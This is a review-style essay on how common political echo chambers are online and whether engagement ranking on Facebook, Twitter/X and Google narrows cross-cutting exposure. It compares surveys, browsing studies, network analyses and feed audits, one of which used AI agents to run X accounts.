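Some people may say they want a range of views because it sounds responsible. Pew asked what is important "for people to" do, which invites an answer about good citizenship, and agreeing committed respondents to nothing. Frimer and colleagues' participants, by contrast, had to read whatever they chose. None of these studies measured how much of the support for variety came from wanting to sound responsible.

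People's answers probably also depend on the type of opponent they have in mind. A question about "sources with a range of political views" may make them think of a respectable newspaper rather than the attacks that were common among opposing tweets in the Twitter audit. Rathje and colleagues' respondents, who approved of nuance and disapproved of outrage, might accept the newspaper and reject the attacks. None of the choice experiments varied political side and civility separately, so they can't show how many opposing posts such people would accept if the posts were polite.

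People may also set different rules for themselves and others. In Pew's survey, 79% were at least somewhat confident that they could check a news story's accuracy, but only 25% were that confident in other people's ability to do so. Someone who feels protected against bias might think others need a broader range of sources. The Reuters Institute found no such gap for impartial news: similar shares of people preferred it for themselves and recommended it for others. But it asked the two questions one after the other, and it notes that some people may have matched their answers to avoid looking hypocritical. The comparison was also about impartial news, which is easier to choose for oneself than news that challenges one's views.

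These differences affect how a platform could use the answers. A survey about what everyone should see could help choose a default setting, but it doesn't show what a particular user wants. A general question about a user's own feed can show that the user wants variety, but an answer of "very important" doesn't specify whether one or five of every ten political posts should come from the other side. A platform can use answers about single posts to rank those posts, but the ranking may change if the other side's posts become more civil.

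A platform could combine the last two kinds of answer by asking users how many of every ten political posts should come from the other side, then using their answers about single posts to choose which ones. A user who asked for three would have 30% cross-cutting exposure even if they strongly preferred posts from their own side, as long as the pool held three opposing posts worth showing. The small pools in the Twitter audit held too few opposing tweets for this method to work.

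## How common echo chambers are in what people read and follow

People's everyday habits are evidence of what they want to read, as are their choices in surveys and experiments. Anyone can already read only their own side's news on the web and follow only their own side's accounts on X, so if most people wanted to shut out their opponents, echo chambers should be common by now. Researchers who track all the news a person reads find few people in echo chambers, but those who map connections between users of a single platform often find two separate camps.

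### What people read

*Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) examined the browsing histories of 50,000 Americans who regularly read online news. They did most of their reading by going directly to the home pages of their favourite outlets, which were typically mainstream. Using social networks and search engines was associated with greater ideological distance between people's news diets, but also with more exposure to the side each person liked less.

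People can see more from opposing outlets even as the average slants of liberal and conservative news diets move further apart. This can happen when partisan sources replace mild ones. Suppose outlets are scored from −1 for the left to +1 for the right. A liberal who reads only a mainstream site at −0.2 and a conservative who reads only one at +0.2 see nothing from the other side, and their diets are 0.4 apart. On social media, the liberal gets four-fifths of their news from a site at −0.6 and the rest from one at +0.4, while the conservative gets four-fifths from a site at +0.6 and the rest from one at −0.4. Opposing outlets now supply 20% of each diet, but the averages are −0.4 and +0.4, twice as far apart as before. The Twitter audit found a similar pattern years later, when engagement ranking replaced moderate tweets with partisan ones from both sides.

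The political scientist Andrew Guess compared the online news diets of Democrats and Republicans in *(Almost) Everything in Moderation* (2021). He measured how much the two groups' distributions overlapped, from 0% if no Democrat had a diet like any Republican's to 100% if the distributions were identical. The overlap was nearly 65% in 2015 and roughly 50% in 2016. If both distributions were bell curves of equal width, the average diets would be about 0.9 standard deviations apart in 2015 and 1.3 in 2016. Most people's diets were fairly moderate, and a small group of partisans accounted for a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

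These figures describe groups. To count individuals in echo chambers, Fletcher, Robertson and Nielsen (2021), in *How Many People Live in Politically Partisan Online News Echo Chambers*, surveyed people in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Norway, Spain, the UK and the US. They counted people who used only outlets that leaned to one side, judging each outlet by the politics of its audience. The literature review from the Reuters Institute gives some of the country figures and similar estimates from other research:

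| People studied | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online news users in seven countries, 2020 survey | Using only outlets that lean to one side | About 5% |
| UK respondents to that survey | Same | About 2% left, 5% right |
| US respondents to that survey | Same | More than 10% |
| UK voters, web tracking, 2019 election | Being in a like-minded news echo chamber | 2% of Labour voters, 4% of Conservative voters |
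| Israelis, web tracking, around the 2013 election | An entirely one-sided partisan diet | 3% |
| UK survey published in 2018 | Almost never seeing political content they disagree with on social media | About 10% |

In all seven countries, more people read no online news than were in a partisan echo chamber. The American figure is the least certain because it was the only one that depended much on which outlets the researchers included.

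Under this strict criterion, someone who reads a partisan newspaper every morning and also uses the BBC website isn't in an echo chamber, because the BBC's audience is politically mixed. That is sensible if an echo chamber has to insulate people from rebuttal. But a Labour voter who reads *The Guardian* and the BBC may still see very little written by conservatives, so low figures for echo chambers don't mean that people get much cross-cutting exposure.

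### Moving the cut-off

A looser definition of an echo chamber counts more people as living in one. If three people get 100%, 80% and 60% of their news from highly partisan outlets on their own side, a cut-off of 100% counts one of them, a cut-off of 75% counts two, and a cut-off of 50% counts all three. The University of Pennsylvania's *On partisan "Echo Chambers"* lets readers see this effect in real browsing data by switching between the 50% and 75% cut-offs and between a lenient and a stringent definition of "highly partisan".

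Estimates of how common echo chambers are also depend on whether researchers score whole outlets or individual pieces of content. Fletcher and colleagues classified outlets, an approach that may miss people who find like-minded articles in mainstream newspapers. A conservative could visit *The New York Times* every day, open only the stories that embarrass Democrats, and appear to have a left-leaning diet. Crooked Timber's *Unbundling and Abundance* describes a comparison of the two methods using Facebook data. When researchers scored individual pieces of content instead of web domains, the politically mixed middle disappeared, the conservative-only cluster grew and a sizeable liberal-only cluster emerged.

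Online data also leave out television. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, point out that television has the larger news audience, so a finding that few Americans are isolated online doesn't show how many are isolated overall. The online figures are still more relevant to choosing how to rank a feed.

### Whom people follow

Eady, Nagler and colleagues (2019) linked a representative survey of Americans to the public Twitter accounts of 1,496 respondents. In *How Many People Live in Political Bubbles on Social Media?*, they estimated the politics of the 642,345 accounts these people followed. They found no evidence of strict echo chambers, in which people on opposite sides have entirely separate news sources. Even the most liberal and most conservative users overlapped considerably, according to *A Systematic Review of Echo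 Chamber Research*.

In *Most Users Do Not Follow Political Elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) studied a random sample of 1.5 million users between 2016 and 2019. Most followed no politicians, pundits or news organisations, and those who did strongly preferred their own side. This preference is compatible with the earlier result. If a liberal follows eight liberal news accounts and two conservative ones, and a conservative does the opposite, both strongly favour their own side but could still have four accounts in common. The majority, who follow no political accounts, would be in neither kind of bubble if their feeds showed only what they followed.

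### Two camps on some platforms, one on others

In *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020) studied over a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the far right. For an echo chamber to exist, they required users to split into opposing camps on a controversial topic and interact mostly with their own camp.

The researchers gave each user a leaning between −1 and +1, based on the news links the user posted or, on Facebook, the pages whose posts the user liked. They then compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of the people that user was connected to:

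$$x_i^N=\frac{1}{k_i}\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the leaning of user $j$, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if user $i$ is connected to user $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $k_i$ is the number of user $i$'s connections. What counted as a connection differed between platforms:

| Platform and topic | Period | Users | Connection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, abortion | One week in June 2016 | 3,995 | Following | Two opposing camps |
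| Facebook, vaccines | Seven years from 2010 | 221,758 | Commenting on the same post | Two opposing camps |
| Reddit, politics forum | 2017 | 240,455 | Replying | One community, leaning left |
| Gab, whole site | November 2017 to October 2018 | 165,162 | Commenting on the same post | One community, leaning right |

They also simulated how a message would spread through each network with an epidemic model. One user starts with the message and passes it to each contact with a fixed probability, and users who have it eventually stop passing it on. On Twitter and Facebook, the message mostly reached people whose leanings resembled the sender's. On Reddit and Gab, the average leaning of the people it reached didn't depend on who sent it.

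Cinelli and colleagues conclude that Facebook and Twitter had echo chambers and that Reddit and Gab did not. They exclude Gab because they require a platform's users to split into two camps. But a right-wing Gab user is surrounded by allies, and so fits the usual definition of someone in an echo chamber better than most people on Twitter do.

An average can also hide contact with opponents. Suppose a user with a leaning of 0.8 follows four accounts with leanings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.4. The average is 0.5, which classes the user as firmly right-wing, although a quarter of the accounts are from the left. Fletcher and colleagues would not count someone with this mix of news sources as being in an echo chamber.

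Cinelli and colleagues suggest that feed algorithms may help create the camps, since Facebook's users split over news as well as vaccines, while Reddit's did not. The Twitter data offer little support for this, because the connections there were follows, and a chronological feed would have drawn on the same two camps. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* cites work that instead attributes Reddit's lack of a split to its customisable recommendations. If that is right, more user control could expose people to a wider range of views. But Reddit also has different users from Facebook and organises its forums by topic, so comparing the platforms can't show which difference matters.

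### What systematic reviews are counting

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, by David Hartmann and colleagues, covers studies published up to the end of 2023. It classes 76 studies as supporting the existence of echo chambers, 27 as mixed and 26 as offering little or no support. The 76 make up 59% of the studies, but that figure doesn't measure how many people are in echo chambers. Many of the 76 showed only that like-minded users cluster together, which can happen while each of them still sees plenty from the other side.

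The results depended heavily on the method. The 85 studies that analysed platform data, usually by mapping networks, tended to find echo chambers, while the 20 surveys tended not to. Terren and Borge's earlier review of 55 studies found the same split between recorded behaviour and people's own reports. One possible reason is that people exaggerate how varied their news is.

Network studies may also find more echo chambers than surveys because they usually look at one platform, while 17 of the 20 surveys covered social media in general or everything people read and watch. The browsing studies help separate this explanation from exaggeration by survey respondents, because they record behaviour, as network studies do, but cover many websites, as surveys do. Their estimates are as low as those from surveys. In the UK, web tracking put 2–4% of voters in echo chambers, compared with about 7% in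 the survey. Exaggeration therefore can't be the main reason surveys find so few people in echo chambers.

Other features of the research probably raise the count. Platform data overrepresent very active users, who tend to be more partisan, and researchers often collect them around elections or disputes. Studies of the US and UK found evidence of echo chambers more often than studies of Germany, France or the Netherlands, and 54 were about the US. Researchers concentrated on Twitter and Facebook because their data were easy to get, so there is little evidence about TikTok or messaging apps.

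Newer reviews do not agree on what an echo chamber is. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread, treats echo chambers on social media as documented and defines them as settings where people are "predominantly exposed" to views like their own. Under that definition, someone who sees 70% like-minded content could be in an echo chamber. The Reuters Institute's review, whose definition also requires insulation from rebuttal, concludes that echo chambers are much less widespread than people assume. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) surveys the many definitions and metrics now in use.

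### What Google shows and what people click

Unlike the studies discussed so far, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) compares what a platform offered people with what they chose from it. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved their search results, which produced 105,327 pages of results from 276 people in 2018 and 227,659 pages from 459 people in 2020. The researchers also recorded which results people visited and which news sites they visited, through search or otherwise.

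Each news site had a score from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to +1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat:

| News | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Visited from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

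In both years, the gap in what people visited overall was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them. The small differences in search results largely reflected people's ages, other characteristics and search terms. Even after accounting for search terms, strong Republicans chose more right-leaning results than independents did, but strong Democrats did not choose significantly more left-leaning ones.

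Robertson and colleagues conclude that people's own choices drive their exposure to partisan news more than Google's algorithm does. This conclusion fits search well, because people of different parties see much the same news sources on Google and choose which to open. It applies less directly to social media, where a ranking model trained on people's past reactions changes what they can choose from next. The data come only from participants who agreed to have their browsing recorded, and cover only desktop computers and the first page of results.

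Even the largest gaps are modest on a scale from −1 to +1. The gap of 0.134 is about the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. But an average gap can come from a few people with very one-sided habits. Suppose a tenth of strong partisans read only sites at +0.7 or −0.7, depending on their party, and everyone else reads identical news. The gap would be 0.14, close to the 2020 gap. This extreme case would fit Guess's finding that a small group of partisans generates much of the traffic to slanted sites.

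Research on YouTube also suggests that what people watch can differ from what a recommender offers. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment by Whittaker and colleagues, who used automated accounts to imitate users and found that YouTube's recommendations amplified extreme content, while those on Reddit and Gab did not. Robertson and colleagues cite a 2021 study of real viewing by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues among the studies that found engagement with problematic content to be rare and concentrated in a small number of people. Automated accounts can show where recommendations lead a user who behaves in a particular way, but not how many people behave that way. These studies also concern extreme content, a narrower subject than the political mix of what people see.

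### Facebook pages and groups up to 2023

Much of this evidence describes platforms that have since changed. Cinelli and colleagues' data end in 2018, and recommended posts have since become a larger part of social media feeds. Almost half of the tweets in the Twitter audit's engagement feeds came from accounts the user didn't follow, so a study that looked only at follows would have missed them.

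Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, give more recent figures on what people choose to follow. They asked 1,115 Americans to share lists of the public pages and groups they followed, sampled a tenth of these, and collected 193 million posts from January 2012 to July 2023. Language models labelled the posts as political or not and scored the political ones from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

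About 18% of the posts available to the average user from the pages and groups they followed were political. The figure was 12% for people aged 18 to 24 and 25% for those aged 65 and over. Most political posts scored between 40 and 60, close to the centre. Black users followed pages and groups that leaned further left than average, and white users followed ones that leaned further right.

Only 16% of the political posts came from political pages and groups. News outlets supplied 44%, and pages and groups with no obvious connection to politics supplied 31%. This limits how precisely people can control the politics they see by choosing whom to follow. Someone who never follows a politician can still see political posts from a hobby group, and may not know the group's slant before joining.

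The researchers recorded participants' age, gender and ethnicity but not their political views, so the study can't show how much of this content was cross-cutting or how many people were in echo chambers. Its results on young people are also hard to interpret. Across all political posts, the content available to people aged 18 to 24 leaned further left than any other age group's. But when the researchers counted only posts scoring below 40 or above 60, 65% of theirs leaned right. Both could be true if young people followed many mildly left-wing pages and a few strongly right-wing ones. The paper also contradicts itself when describing the results for men and women.

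Zaman and colleagues also estimate that Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which favoured posts that start conversations, raised the political share of content by 15.5% in relative terms during the first year. They suggest that the change filtered out non-political posts. But their data cover what pages and groups published, not what Facebook displayed, so the estimate is better evidence of a change in publishing than in exposure. Pages and groups also supplied only about 30–40% of what people saw in their feeds in 2021 and 2022.

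### If a feed gave choice more weight

These studies cover several kinds of choice, and a feed could give weight to any of them. Robertson and colleagues recorded clicks, which are revealed preferences that engagement ranking already uses. They found that people click on more partisan news than Google shows them, which is at least as much a reason to worry about feeds trained on clicks as about feeds that ask people what they want.

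Visiting a favourite news site directly and following an account are more deliberate choices, and most people who make them end up with mainstream news or little politics at all. In the Twitter audit, the chronological feed, which came from people's follows, had a larger share of moderate political tweets than the engagement feed and a smaller share from the opposing political side. Giving more weight to deliberate choices could therefore reduce cross-cutting exposure without putting most people in an echo chamber, because neutral content would replace some posts from both sides.

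The effect would be stronger for the small minority who already seek out only their own side. Removing the ranking model might not protect them. *Opinion dynamics* describes a simulation by Geschke and colleagues in which echo chambers formed from individual biases alone. Average exposure could also hide what happened to this group. Suppose 16% of the political posts in every user's feed come from the other side, and a new ranking removes all of these posts for one user in twenty but leaves everyone else's feed unchanged. Average cross-cutting exposure would fall only to 15.2%.

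## Audits of live feeds: does engagement ranking narrow political exposure?

Researchers who audit live feeds measure how ranking changes political exposure by comparing the posts a user could have seen with the posts the platform showed. Records of what people follow and read can't be used to measure this. On Facebook, ranking removed a little cross-cutting content from some parts of the feed and may have added some elsewhere. On X, ranking seems to show left-leaning users more posts from the other side and right-leaning users fewer.

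### Facebook in 2014: from the pool to the click

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic published the first measurements of how much cross-cutting news is lost between the stories available to users and the ones they click. They studied 10.1 million American adults who had stated their political views on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, they tracked 226,000 news stories on subjects such as politics and world affairs. They scored each story by the average politics of the people who shared it, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as cross-cutting for a liberal, regardless of what it argued.

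Friends shared these stories with people in the study 3.8 billion times. The stories appeared on users' screens 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times. The cross-cutting share fell at each stage:

| Stage | Cross-cutting share for liberals | Cross-cutting share for conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Stories shared by random Facebook users | 45% | 40% |
| Stories shared by the user's friends | 24% | 35% |
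| Stories shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
| Stories the user clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

The first two rows are the researchers' figures, and the last two follow from the selection rates they report.

The largest loss of cross-cutting exposure came before any ranking, especially for liberals, whose friends shared relatively few conservative stories. Facebook's ranking then made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely to appear than a like-minded one for liberals ($w = 0.92$ in the exposure formula) and 5% less likely for conservatives ($w = 0.95$). Among stories that appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click on a cross-cutting story than on a like-minded one, and conservatives were 17% less likely, after adjusting for the story's position in the feed.

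Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure more than the algorithm did. If "choices" means clicks, their figures support this only for conservatives. For liberals, the ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicks. The conclusion holds for both groups if choosing friends also counts as a choice, but people mostly make Facebook friends through school, family and work, and seldom pick them for their politics.

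### What the critics disputed

The communication scholar Christian Sandvig, in *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015), objected that the researchers had studied an unusual group. Only 9% of Facebook users gave a political affiliation, and the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those affiliations, which left about 4% of users. In a follow-up, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the researchers said their sample covered 25% of active American adults. The percentages differ because the 10.1 million people in the sample are 4% of about 250 million people but 25% of about 40 million.

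The researchers acknowledged that people who state their politics publicly may be more politically engaged than others. Their preliminary analysis found that users with a weaker stated affiliation had more cross-cutting content at every stage. An average user's feed was therefore probably more mixed than the table suggests, but this doesn't show whether ranking affected average users differently.

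Sandvig also objected to comparing the algorithm with users' choices at all, since users can choose only from what the algorithm has already selected. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint in Noema, and added that the effects of the algorithm and of users' choices were fairly close in size. Facebook's ranking also took account of which friends and websites a user had interacted with before, so it depended partly on choices that earlier rankings had shaped.

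This is a good reason not to divide the blame between users and Facebook. Someone deciding whether to replace the ranking doesn't need that division, but does need to know how the feed compares with what friends shared. The difference was about one percentage point for each side. The comparison leaves out slower effects, though. Solomon Messing, one of the study's three authors, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the original claim had ignored Facebook's friend recommendations, which help determine whose posts are available.

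### Facebook in 2020: websites or single stories

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election to compare the political news they could have seen with what they saw and what they engaged with. Segregation between liberal and conservative audiences was high, and it rose at each stage. A substantial part of the news had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent. Most of the content that Facebook's fact-checking programme identified as misinformation was in that part.

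The segregation index measures how much the items conservatives see differ from those liberals see, which is not the same as a loss of cross-cutting content. It is the average conservative share of the audience for items conservatives see, minus the same average for items liberals see. It runs from 0, when both groups see the same items, to 1, when they have none in common.

The result depends on whether an "item" is a website or a single story. Suppose 90 conservatives and 10 liberals watch one YouTube video, while 10 conservatives and 90 liberals watch another. If the item is the website, everyone visited YouTube, so the index is 0. If the item is the video, the audience was 82% conservative on average for conservatives and 18% for liberals, so the index is 0.64.

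In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that segregation rose after ranking when measured by website, but did not change meaningfully when measured by individual story. Messing argued for measuring by story, because a website such as YouTube or Reddit looks moderate on average even though it carries highly partisan material from both sides.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall average hid real effects. In the story-level data, ranking increased segregation for posts by users and pages, but greatly reduced it for posts in groups. They also pointed out that the distribution of audiences became more polarised after ranking by either method, and that the one-sided cluster on the right grew.

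The two Facebook studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. The 2015 study scored individual stories shared by friends and excluded pages and groups. It found that ranking slightly narrowed political exposure, and the later study found the same for posts by users. In groups, the later study found that ranking widened it.

In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing reads the 2020 data as showing that ranking made both liberals' and conservatives' feeds more liberal than the pools of posts they were drawn from. That would have raised cross-cutting exposure for conservatives and lowered it for liberals. Messing suspects that Facebook removed or demoted more conservative content because it broke the company's rules more often. A segregation index can miss a shift like this, because the gap between two audiences stays the same if both move left by the same amount.

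Messing observes that liberals saw far more cross-cutting content in 2020 than in the first study, in 2014, and conservatives saw less. González-Bailón and colleagues found that sources popular with conservatives were more prevalent on Facebook in 2020 than sources popular with liberals. But users already shared slightly more conservative stories than liberal ones in 2014, so it is unclear how much of the change in exposure came from the mix of available news.

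### Stated values and the feed on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, by Ziv Epstein and colleagues (August 2026), examines whether X promotes posts that express what its users say they value. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 715 American users. Participants installed a browser extension that collected their chronological "Following" feed and ranked "For You" feed. They also completed a survey about 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, including caring, tradition and societal security.

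A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated, for posts from followed accounts, whether expressing a given value made a post more or less likely to be promoted to the For You feed. Finally, they compared the order in which the algorithm favoured the 19 values with the order in which each participant ranked them. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They did the same for the posts people liked, reposted and replied to:

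| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to amplify the posts that fitted those values less well. The correlation for amplified posts was −0.15 across all participants. Participants only partly noticed this, as both Democrats and Republicans thought the algorithm was slightly aligned with their values, though Democrats rated its alignment lower.

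Epstein and colleagues repeated the study with a preregistered plan and found a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The misalignment for Democrats is therefore well supported, but the correlation for Republicans is close to zero and changed sign between the two studies.

The algorithm promoted posts about tradition, obeying rules and societal security, and demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone's welfare. The researchers appear to have compared every participant with a single set of amplification estimates calculated across all users. If so, the gap between the parties could arise without X treating Democrats and Republicans differently, because promoting tradition over caring better suits people who share those priorities.

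### Did replies teach the algorithm?

Epstein and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on replies. Likes and reposts went to posts that matched people's values, but Democrats' replies leaned slightly toward posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Twitter's formula reportedly counted a reply 27 times as much as a like in 2023. At that weight, and with every other interaction counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. X's algorithm might then have responded to Democrats' replies by showing them more posts they were likely to argue with, which would have drawn more replies.

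The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement analysis used 961 labelled interactions from 149 people, so 6.8% would be about 65 replies. The correlations for replies are also close to zero for both parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test with a larger sample.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most interactions were likes and reposts, which matched users' values. Epstein was more cautious in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), suggesting that X may carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may argue more often with posts they dislike.

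X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some support to the explanation based on replies. According to 404 Media, Bier confirmed that X had once favoured replies and wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait" (posts that provoke anger). But Bier said this was no longer true. In July 2026 X had multiplied the reply predictor by 15 for posts from a user's friends, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

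In the earlier example of a friend's holiday photo and an inflammatory political post, the new multiplier would raise the photo's score from 0.154 to 0.91, well above the political post's 0.30. It would also raise the scores of friends' political posts, which probably come from the user's own side more often than strangers' posts do. The change may therefore have reduced cross-cutting exposure along with the anger, but Bier gave no figures on the political mix of feeds.

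### A clash of values isn't always a political opponent

The study of values doesn't measure cross-cutting exposure. Suppose a Democrat who ranks caring above security sees a Democratic mayor's post about hiring more police. The post clashes with the user's values but comes from the user's own party. A Republican senator's post about helping foster children would match the user's values but be cross-cutting, because it comes from the other party. A feed could therefore become less aligned with someone's values while its share of cross-cutting posts rose, fell or stayed the same.

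The researchers also measured amplification only among posts from accounts that users already followed. They left out recommended posts from other accounts, and those accounts probably include many of a user's political opponents.

Across the platform, the posts with the most engagement expressed values closer to those of Republicans. A ranking that favoured such posts might well show Democrats more posts by conservatives, but testing this requires labelling the posts by their politics.

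### AI agents compare the two feeds

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) labeled posts by their politics. They ran 1,120 X accounts from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 invented personas, which the researchers based on census data and survey research about political types.

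Each agent chose accounts to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed X for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, half in the For You feed and half in the Following feed. The agent could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The agents saw more than 200,000 posts.

For each type of post, the researchers calculated an amplification ratio:

$$A=\left(\frac{r_{\text{For You}}}{r_{\text{Following}}}-1\right)\times 100\%$$

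Here $r$ is the share of a feed's posts that are of that type. For instance, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed, so an amplification ratio of 23.3% means they made up about 18.4% of the For You feed.

| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
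| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |

Three of these changes could be due to chance: the changes in left-leaning posts across all accounts and among left-leaning accounts, and the change in toxic posts among right-leaning accounts.

X amplified right-leaning posts by about the same amount for left- and right-leaning accounts. Left-leaning accounts did not receive more left-leaning posts, so X was not simply giving people more of their own politics. This fits a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which found that X amplified conservative content.

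The same tilt raised cross-cutting exposure for left-leaning accounts and lowered it for right-leaning ones. It multiplied the odds that a partisan post came from the other side by about 1.24 for left-leaning accounts and about 0.67 for right-leaning ones. If 30% of the partisan posts in each account's Following feed were cross-cutting, the share in the For You feed would be about 35% for a left-leaning account and 22% for a right-leaning one. That right-leaning feed would be lopsided but would still include opposing posts, so Morosini and colleagues' description of the result as an asymmetric echo chamber is too strong for a change of this size.

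The agents could read replies but never write them, so angry replies from the agents can't explain why left-leaning accounts received more right-leaning posts. X's ranking may have responded to the agents' other actions, or favoured posts that were popular with users in general. This doesn't rule out the loop Epstein and colleagues propose, but it shows that X's feed could lean right without that loop.

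The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these ratios reflect both the different pool of posts and the ranking. They are therefore a good guide to what happens when a user switches feeds, but not to what the ranking does with a fixed set of posts.

The timing and the agents' behaviour may also have affected the results. Donald Trump had just won the election, and right-wing posts may have been unusually popular. All the accounts were new, so X had little data on them. The researchers also instructed the agents to act on at least one post in five, far more often than real users do, which may have given X more data to use in ranking their feeds.

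### Account recommendations and the later pool

Both audits of X treat the Following feed as the baseline, but platforms also influence whom people follow. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested this influence on Twitter before the 2022 US midterm elections. It used 20 automated accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter recommended under "Who to Follow", and the other half followed accounts retweeted by people they already followed.

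The researchers compared these accounts with 928 real followers of the same candidates. They labelled an account as left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from influencers on that side, and as neutral otherwise. Here is the average share of followed accounts that belonged to the first candidate's side:

| How the network grew | First followed a Democrat | First followed a Republican |
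|---|---|---|
| Twitter's recommendations | 41% | 20% |
| Real users' own choices | 47% | 43% |
| Accounts retweeted by those already followed | 51% | 79% |

Twitter's recommendations produced the least one-sided networks, and retweets the most one-sided. Real users' networks fell in between, perhaps because people find accounts in both ways. The difference was much larger on the Republican side, where some automated accounts followed more left-leaning accounts than right-leaning ones.

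The share of accounts from a user's own side can fall without the share from the other side rising, because some accounts are neutral. Duskin and colleagues report an index that they interpret as showing more ties between the parties. But in five of the six groups, the index equals the share of followed accounts outside the user's side minus the share inside it, so it seems to count neutral accounts as outside the user's side. The recommendations clearly reduced the share of accounts from people's own side, but the averages don't show how much of that share went to opposing accounts rather than neutral ones.

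The recommended accounts also followed one another more often than the retweeted accounts did. Researchers who identify echo chambers by mapping tightly connected groups could therefore have found one here, even though the recommended accounts were more politically mixed.

Later feeds draw on these followed accounts. For an account that began with a Republican, the right-leaning share of followed accounts was 79% when it chose them from retweets and 20% when it chose them from recommendations. By comparison, Facebook's 2014 ranking changed the cross-cutting share by about one percentage point. If account recommendations have a similar effect on real users, an audit that starts from the Following feed will miss much of a platform's influence. The AI agents on X chose whom to follow from the platform's suggestions, and their Following feeds already contained more than twice as many right-leaning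 posts as left-leaning ones.

The experiment had at most five accounts in each group, and a few early follows could have led an account to unusual recommendations. The accounts never liked or posted anything, so Twitter could not tailor its recommendations to that activity. Real users also decide which recommendations to accept, and people who strongly prefer their own side may ignore those from the other side.

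### More opponents, but angrier ones

The audits don't show that engagement ranking generally narrows political exposure. The table gives the factor by which each feed multiplied the odds that a partisan post came from the other side. A factor below 1 means the feed narrowed exposure.

| Feed | Left-leaning users | Right-leaning users |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2014, news shared by friends | 0.92 | 0.95 |
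| Twitter audit, February 2023 | about 2.0 | about 0.95 |
| X, November 2024, AI agents | about 1.24 | about 0.67 |

The Facebook figures compare the ranked feed with everything friends shared. The other figures compare it with a chronological feed, so they include the effect of recommended posts from other accounts. On Facebook in 2020, ranking probably had the reverse effect, widening exposure for conservatives and narrowing it for liberals. A platform-wide tilt towards one side's content would explain the later results better than a tendency to show each user more content from their own side.

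The tone of the extra opposing posts on X matters as much as their number. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostility towards political opponents, and most of the opposing tweets in those feeds attacked the reader's side. In the audit by AI agents, the left-leaning accounts that received more right-leaning posts also received 80% more toxic posts. The researchers don't report which side wrote the toxic posts, so some may have been attacks on conservatives. Most posts were not toxic. The average share of toxic posts in the Following feed was 3.9%, and an 80% increase on that would be about 7%.

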